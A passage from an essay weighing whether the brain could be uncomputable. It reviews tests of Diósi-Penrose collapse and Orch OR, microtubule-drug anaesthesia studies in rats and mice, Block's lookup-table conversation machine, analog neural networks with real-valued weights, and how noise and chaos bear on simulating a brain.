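McQueen thinks this goes too far. The result rules out Diósi's original model, in which R₀ is the size of a nucleus, but other physicists had already objected in 1990 that this model would produce too much radiation. The result doesn't rule out a version with a larger R₀, or the formula t = ħ/E_G, since the formula doesn't by itself determine whether a collapse gives particles a kick.

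Several of the same physicists applied the new limit to Orch OR in 2022. If R₀ is large enough to explain why the predicted radiation wasn't detected, each tubulin contributes much less to E_G. According to McQueen, they calculated that a collapse after 25 milliseconds would then need 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons. A human brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, so this combination of Orch OR with Diósi's model fails. However, McQueen points out that Hameroff and Penrose never advocated this combination and no longer rely on the 25-millisecond figure.

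In Diósi's model collapse is gradual, while in Penrose's it is instantaneous and works backwards in time. After a collapse, the particle has always been roughly where it ended up, so it never receives a large kick. This would explain the missing radiation, but Penrose's version lacks a complete mathematical model, which makes it hard to derive predictions that could test it. McQueen thinks Penrose may reasonably wait for better concepts, since the existing precise models have problems of their own. The experiment has still ruled out a precise version of the theory, and the version its inventors prefer has survived partly because it is less precise.

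Physicists have since used other detectors. McQueen cites a stricter limit from the Majorana Demonstrator experiment, for which the collaboration later published a correction, and *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) cites a search with XENONnT, a dark-matter detector. A more direct test would be to put a small object in a superposition and see whether it collapses after about ħ/E_G. Dirk Bouwmeester's group has worked towards such an experiment. Observing this collapse would be a major discovery, but it wouldn't show that the collapse is uncomputable, because a random collapse would pass the same test.

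### Anaesthetics and microtubules

If consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disrupting those processes. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) reports that energy travelled 6.6 nanometres along microtubules in a solution, but 5.6 when the anaesthetic etomidate was added and 5.8 with another, isoflurane. The change is real but modest, and many things that happen to proteins in a solution have no effect on consciousness.

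Researchers have tested in animals whether drugs that act on microtubules change how anaesthetics work. Ma and Wang say that, according to Orch OR, drugs that stabilise microtubules should delay or weaken anaesthesia. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave eight rats a stabiliser called epothilone B and measured how long each took under isoflurane to lose its righting reflex, meaning that it no longer turned over when placed on its back. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after receiving the drug (*p* = 0.0016), and seven of the eight took longer.

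The researchers who timed the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug, but every session with the drug came after the sessions without it. By then the rats might have become more tolerant of isoflurane. Four other rats that never received the drug took 69 seconds longer by the end of their first series of sessions, though that series lasted longer. Khan and colleagues argue that tolerance could account for at most about 40 seconds, and they found no upward trend before the drug. But when they left out eight unusual sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the whole increase was 13 to 43 seconds, and tolerance could account for almost all of that.

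Li, You and colleagues (2025), in *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, had separate treated and untreated groups, with eleven or twelve mice in each. They measured the concentration of isoflurane at which half the mice lost their righting reflex:

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.75% | 0.97% |
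| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises them | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Mice given epothilone D needed less anaesthetic, although the theory predicted that they would need more. Paclitaxel had a small effect in the predicted direction, but it enters the brain poorly. Ma and Wang say that the study broadly replicated the rat experiment. Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, appears to mean this study when he says in *Conscious active inference II* (2025) that work in mice "dramatically confirmed" an interaction between such drugs and isoflurane. The results in mice do support an interaction, but not the claim that stabilising microtubules protects against anaesthesia. The brain-penetrating drug most like the one in the rat experiment had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the drugs' effects differed because the drugs bind to tubulin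 differently. They also admit that plain saline was not an ideal comparison for drugs first dissolved in other liquids.

Isoflurane also acts on other parts of cells. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (2025) describes mice with a small genetic change that stops isoflurane from activating one kind of calcium channel. These mice also resisted the anaesthetic, so microtubules are at most one of several targets.

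Even a clear effect through microtubules could have an ordinary explanation. Microtubules carry materials around neurons and help maintain their structure, so a drug that alters them could change how neurons respond to isoflurane without any quantum superposition. To support Orch OR specifically, experimenters would need to show that anaesthetics disrupt the quantum state the theory proposes in a living brain, and that this disruption causes the loss of consciousness.

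### Quantum doesn't mean uncomputable

Even if all these experiments had supported Hameroff and Penrose, the brain would still be computable as long as the collapses followed the usual quantum probabilities.

A quantum theory of the brain can involve only computable physics. The physicist Matthew Fisher, for example, has proposed that phosphorus nuclei in different neurons could become entangled and help the neurons release signalling chemicals at the same time. Ma and Wang describe a test in mice that compared calcium-43, whose nuclei are slightly magnetic, with calcium-40, whose nuclei are not. If Fisher's mechanism mattered for consciousness, the two might affect anaesthesia differently, but the experimenters found no significant difference. Even if Fisher is right, the brain would be doing something like quantum computing, which an ordinary computer can simulate, however slowly.

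Ma and Wang blur this distinction when they write that quantum mechanisms in the brain might imply "computational capacities beyond classical Turing models". Quantum mechanisms alone could at most make the brain compute faster. An uncomputable brain would also require Penrose's extra assumption about how collapse selects a result.

None of these experiments tests that assumption, because none records the results of collapses in microtubules and compares them with the quantum probabilities. The Gran Sasso team counted flashes of radiation, and the animal experiments measured when rats and mice stopped turning over. If the results of collapses differed from the quantum probabilities, that would be evidence that present quantum theory is wrong, but a computable rule might also explain the difference.

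### Experience in the electromagnetic field

Neurons produce electric currents, so every active brain has a changing electromagnetic field. Around 2000, Susan Pockett and Johnjoe McFadden separately proposed that experience belongs to this field and not to the neurons that produce it. McFadden argues that the field combines information from many neurons at once and influences when they fire.

These theories don't need uncomputable functions. A program can calculate the field at a point in the brain by adding up the contributions of the nearby currents. For a thousand currents and a thousand points, the program has to add a million contributions, while the physical field combines them all at once. The field might process information faster or more efficiently, but a Turing machine could still calculate the result to any required accuracy.

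A simulation that included the field could therefore reproduce its effects on the neurons. Pockett and McFadden could still deny that the simulation would have our experience, because the computer's electromagnetic field would be nothing like the brain's. This objection is closer to Searle's than to Penrose's, and an engineer might be able to meet it by building hardware that produces the right kind of field.

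## Whether a finite or approximate simulation is enough

Even if Penrose is right that the brain contains an uncomputable process, a person lives for a finite time and takes in a finite amount of information. Every function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, so some program would do whatever that person would do in any situation they could meet. That program might feel nothing, though, and a program that copied the workings of the person's brain could probably do so only approximately.

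### Finite tables

Any function with a finite number *n* of possible inputs is computable. If the inputs are x₁ to xₙ and their values are y₁ to yₙ, a program can compare its input with each xᵢ in turn and print yᵢ when they match. It stops with the right answer after at most *n* comparisons. This proof works even if nobody knows the values.

This applies even to part of the halting function. For the first million pairs of a program and an input, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in a table with 1s and 0s. One of them is correct, and a program that stores it computes h for those pairs. A much shorter program can store only *m*, the number of these million runs that eventually stop, which takes 20 bits. It runs all the pairs in rotation until *m* of them have stopped, then gives the others 0s because they will never stop. This might take far longer than the age of the universe, but it would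 finish. However, no program can supply the right *m* for every length of list, because that would solve the halting problem.

A person's behaviour function maps everything her senses have received so far to what she does next. If her senses deliver 10 million bits a second and she lives for 80 years, or about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, she receives about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, which would fit on fewer than 200 large hard drives. But a table of the function needs a row for every series of inputs she might have received. There are about 2 to the power 2.5 × 10¹⁶ of those, a number with about 7.6 quadrillion digits. The table would need more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe just to cover the first 27 millionths of a second of her life.

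The input rate is only a guess, but any finite rate gives a finite table. If she sometimes acts at random, the table can list the probability of each action to as many decimal places as we like.

The calculation also assumes that extremely small differences in light or sound don't affect her. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block defends this assumption by imagining a surface over all your sense organs that rounds off every stimulus. He argues that fine enough rounding would make no difference to your mind or behaviour.

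Option C is therefore false if it means that no program could match a person's behaviour over a lifetime. Penrose can still argue that no program of a realistic size could do so, or that a person with unlimited time and memory would eventually outdo any program. The second claim is closer to his argument, which is about what mathematicians can grasp in principle.

### Block's conversational machine

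Block used a table to argue that sensible conversation isn't enough for intelligence. In an hour, people can type only finitely many different conversations. Block imagined a large team of programmers recording every conversation in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After you reply, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

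Block gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations from arbitrary figures for how many sentences make sense and how many fit into an hour. Nobody could build the machine, but a merely possible machine is enough to refute the view he is attacking, because that view is about what intelligence is. He concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

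*Psychologism and Behaviorism* is about intelligence, but its machine is also a problem for anyone who thinks the right behaviour is enough for experience. If you tell the machine that your mother has died, it finds the matching conversations and prints something kind, much as it does when you ask about the weather. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that what matters is the machine's linguistic behaviour and not its inner processes. Even if that is right about intelligence, we would need another argument to show that the machine feels sorry for you.

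Most functionalists can agree with Block about the table, because it has none of the internal organisation they think experience depends on. They might add that if the programmers worked out Aunt Bertha's replies by running detailed simulations of her, plenty of experience occurred while they were making the table. A table can therefore simulate behaviour, but this leaves open whether the machine has any experience.

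One objection is that the machine fails as soon as the conversation lasts more than an hour. Block replies that the programmers could record longer conversations, and that people can't talk forever either. He accepts that we probably have an unlimited capacity for conversation if we ignore death, boredom and limited memory. But to describe that capacity, we have to say how the mechanisms inside a person would work if they had more memory. Similarly, nothing Penrose's idealised mathematician does in an actual lifetime distinguishes her from a lookup table, so the claim that she surpasses every program has to be about what is inside her.

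Block also imagines a computer that calculates the paths of all the particles in your body and uses the results to control a robot. It doesn't need an enormous table, because it solves the same equations again and again. He thinks this machine wouldn't be intelligent either, since it would only be calculating the paths of particles to mimic you. A functionalist has more reason to disagree about this machine, because the calculation would follow everything that happens in your brain.

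### How many states a brain can have

If a brain can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, its transition function might be a finite table too. The Bekenstein bound, the limit on information that supports Aaronson's case for computable physics, would allow about 10⁶⁸ qubits in a sphere 20 centimetres across, large enough to hold a brain. The states of these qubits form a continuum, but states that are very close together give almost the same measurement results, so a finite list can cover them all to any chosen accuracy.

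Aaronson calls the limit an upper bound, and possibly an extremely loose one. It allows for undiscovered particles and the details of spacetime. But it depends on gravity, because without gravity, quantum field theory needs infinitely many qubits to describe even a small region. No experiment has confirmed what happens when gravity and quantum field theory are combined.

A system with finitely many states can still be uncomputable. The rewired lamp that displays values of the halting function has two states, on and off, but its next state depends on how many steps have passed. If a brain always followed the same rule and nothing outside affected it, a finite table would contain the whole rule. If the rule changed over time, a table could still cover 80 years, but there might be no program that could extend the table correctly forever.

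### Networks with infinitely precise connections

If physical quantities really have infinitely many digits, a small system can hold an infinite amount of information. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, designed a neural network that would use it. The network has a fixed number of processors, each with a level between 0 and 1. At each step, the new level of processor *i* is

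xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σⱼ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ).

Here xⱼ(t) is the present level of processor *j*, uⱼ(t) is an external input, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers called weights. The function σ turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves numbers in between unchanged.

If all the weights are fractions, these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Just one irrational weight, if it is the right one, is enough for a network to compute the halting function. For any yes-or-no function of strings of 0s and 1s, some network computes it, though the time it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the string.

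The method stores the answers in the digits of the weight. For example, the weight could be the uncomputable number K, whose digits are the values of the halting function. A network can find the *n*th value by repeatedly multiplying K by 10 and removing the leading digit until the *n*th digit comes first. Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction uses roughly 1,000 processors and a weight that encodes an infinite series of circuits, one for each input length. Each circuit handles only finitely many inputs, so it computes a computable function, but there may be no program that generates the whole series.

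As with the uncomputable wave, the uncomputable information must be present from the start. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, showed that a network's computational power depends on how much information its weights contain. A weight of π adds no computational power, because a program can generate its digits.

Reading the hundredth digit of K requires an accuracy of about one part in 10¹⁰⁰. Siegelmann and Sontag say that their networks can tolerate small enough errors, but the errors must get smaller as the network reads more digits. They also compare the weights to the stiffness of a spring. Over any finite time, a spring with fractions as constants would behave in the same general way as one with the exact values, which affect only its long-term behaviour. So a network with suitable fractions as weights could do the same job over 80 years.

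### What noise takes away

Neurons are nowhere near accurate enough to read the hundredth digit of anything. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, proved that even a tiny amount of noise reduces such networks to finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states and no tape. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The system works in steps, and its possible states lie within a bounded region.
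- After each step, noise moves the state at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly, except perhaps at a limited number of boundaries.
- The system's answers are right with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin, however long the input is.

The theorem covers networks of spiking neurons, even with unlimited time and weights that can be any real numbers. The state of such a network includes the exact times at which each neuron has recently fired.

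Noise turns an exact state into a probability distribution over states. Two nearly identical distributions give nearly the same probability of each later answer, so the system can't reliably use the difference between them. Only finitely many distributions differ enough to matter, and a finite automaton can have one state for each.

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has an even more drastic effect. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a network with this kind of noise can't reliably detect whether a long input began with a 0. At each step, the noise has some small chance, *c*, of putting the network in a state unrelated to its previous one. Any difference made by the first symbol is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − *c* at each step. If *c* is 1 per cent, less than 1/20,000 of the difference remains after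 1,000 steps.

The theorem implies only that the memory fades eventually. If *c* is small enough, this could take much longer than a lifetime, so the theorem is consistent with 80-year-olds remembering their childhoods. Maass and Orponen also proved that a network can simulate any finite automaton with perfect reliability if the noise never exceeds a certain size.

Siegelmann, who helped design the infinitely precise network, later generalised these results in *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*. The paper shows that, under very mild conditions, noisy systems of this sort are no more powerful than finite automata, so the network would have little of its power in practice.

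These theorems are about which questions a noisy system can answer reliably. They don't imply that a finite automaton would go through the same states as a brain, since noise would make even the same brain go through different states each time. They also assume that the noise contains no useful information. If apparent noise in a neuron followed an uncomputable law, the theorems wouldn't apply.

### Living a different life

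A brain simulation would have to start from approximate measurements, and in a chaotic system small errors grow. If errors in a simulated brain doubled every hundredth of a second, an initial error of one part in 10³⁰ in any quantity would grow as large as the quantity itself after 100 doublings, which would take one second.

A program with more digits could do better. Eighty years contain about 2.5 × 10¹¹ hundredths of a second, so the program would need about that many extra binary digits, or 32 gigabytes, for each quantity. This is finite, so chaos alone doesn't make a brain uncomputable. But nobody could measure a brain that precisely, and the uncertainty principle limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be defined.

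The simulation would therefore soon say something that the real person didn't. A weather simulation likewise can't predict the date of a storm next year, but it still produces realistic storms. For some chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that an approximate calculation stays close to the exact path the system would take from a slightly different starting point. Nobody has proved this for brains, but if it is true of them, the simulation follows a life that the person could have lived.

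This divergence would matter to anyone trying to predict what she will do, and it means the simulation wouldn't have exactly the experiences she goes on to have. But that is hardly a reason to think it would have no experience at all. If one molecule in your brain had been somewhere else yesterday, you might be thinking about something different now, but you would still be conscious. Someone who hopes to survive as a program could probably accept the divergence too, since her biological future could also have gone many different ways.

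A simulation can use random bits to stand in for any truly random quantum events in the brain. These bits don't let a program compute any new functions if it must give the right answer at least, say, two thirds of the time on every input. If the program uses 100 random bits, a second program without random bits can try all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences and give the answer that comes up most often.

There is no obvious reason why experience would require the bits to be random. Engineers could record the random bits from one run of a simulated brain and reuse them in a second run. The simulated neurons would do exactly what they did before, even though nothing in the second run was left to chance. If only the first run involved experience, then whether a simulated person felt pain would depend on where the bits came from. The random events that affect one simulated life also form a finite list, so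 some program without a random source would reproduce that life exactly, although nobody would know which program until the life was over.

### Whether experience could depend on exact values

Someone who thinks no approximation is good enough could begin with Siegelmann's (1996) point that physical systems evolve according to the values of their constants, not binary representations of them. We round those values when we describe the system. The theorems about noise don't settle the matter, because they concern answers that someone can read off reliably, and nobody has to read off an experience for it to occur.

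Some properties do depend on exact values. The combined motion of two ideal pendulums eventually repeats if the ratio of their rates is 3/2, but never repeats if the ratio is √2. With a ratio of 1.41421356, which is very close to √2, the motion would still repeat after a long time. If experience requires a motion in the brain that never exactly repeats, a simulation with fixed memory and no further input can't contain one, because such a simulation must eventually stop or return to an earlier state.

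Heat constantly jostles everything in the brain, so an experience that required a ratio of exactly 3/2 would flicker on and off. An experience that only required the ratio to be irrational would almost certainly avoid this problem, because almost all real numbers are irrational and a ratio changed at random by noise will almost certainly be irrational too. Irrationality could therefore survive any amount of noise in a brain and still be absent from the numbers in every simulation.

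This view is coherent but hard to believe. If physical quantities vary continuously, nearly everything has this sort of property, including rocks, so having that property does little to explain why brains are conscious. The voltages in the computer running the simulation would have it too. If those voltages count, the computer isn't missing anything. If they are the wrong kind of physical process to count, the objection is no longer about exact values and is much like Searle's.

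Suppose someone's neurons rounded every quantity to a hundred decimal places. Chaos could amplify the rounding errors and change the course of her life, but she would still talk about her pains just as we do. If experience requires exact values, she feels nothing and her reports of pain are mistaken, which is the same problem that arises in Chalmers's replacement argument.

Exact values would matter more if they had a systematic effect, as K does in a neural network. The brain might contain a number like K and use it to produce both experience and behaviour. But in an 80-year life it could use only finitely many of the number's digits, and a fraction that matched those digits would have the same effects. The remaining digits could matter to experience only if they affected it without affecting anything else in the brain.

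### What an experiment could show

Suppose that neuroscientists found a structure in the brain that seemed to compute the halting function, and tested it on a million programs. They could confirm a correct "halts" answer by running the program until it stopped. They could sometimes prove a correct "runs forever" answer, but no general method would always work. Even if they knew that all the answers were right, a program could produce the same answers from a stored list, so no input-output experiment alone can show that a brain is uncomputable. Such an experiment also can't show that a brain is computable, because infinitely many uncomputable functions fit any finite set of results.

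The results could still rule out programs of limited size and speed. A stored list of a million answers takes up space, and the program that stores only the 20-bit number *m* may need an extremely long time to run. If a tiny structure answered a million very hard questions correctly in one second, it would be hard to believe it worked like an ordinary computer. But this conclusion would depend on a physical theory of how much information the structure could hold and how fast it could work.

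Unpredictable behaviour isn't good evidence of uncomputability either. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, Mateus Araújo asked how we could distinguish particles that obeyed an uncomputable law from particles that behaved randomly. If we don't know which law to test, we can't distinguish them with finitely many measurements.

A well-tested physical theory could provide the evidence. No finite number of measurements can prove that energy is always conserved, but physicists have good reason to believe it because it is part of theories that have passed many tests. A theory might similarly predict that a particle will go left if a program encoded in its surroundings eventually stops, and right if the program runs forever. Physicists could test it with programs whose behaviour they already knew. If it passed thousands of these tests and also explained other things about particles, they would have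 good reason to believe its predictions about other programs. A computable theory could make the same predictions about every program tested so far and different ones about the rest, but without some independent reason for the difference, physicists would have no more reason to believe it than to believe that gravity will stop working next year.

Physicists would then have good reason to believe in an uncomputable process, even though they had observed only a finite part of what it does. Neuroscientists would still have to find the process in the brain and show that it affects what neurons do.
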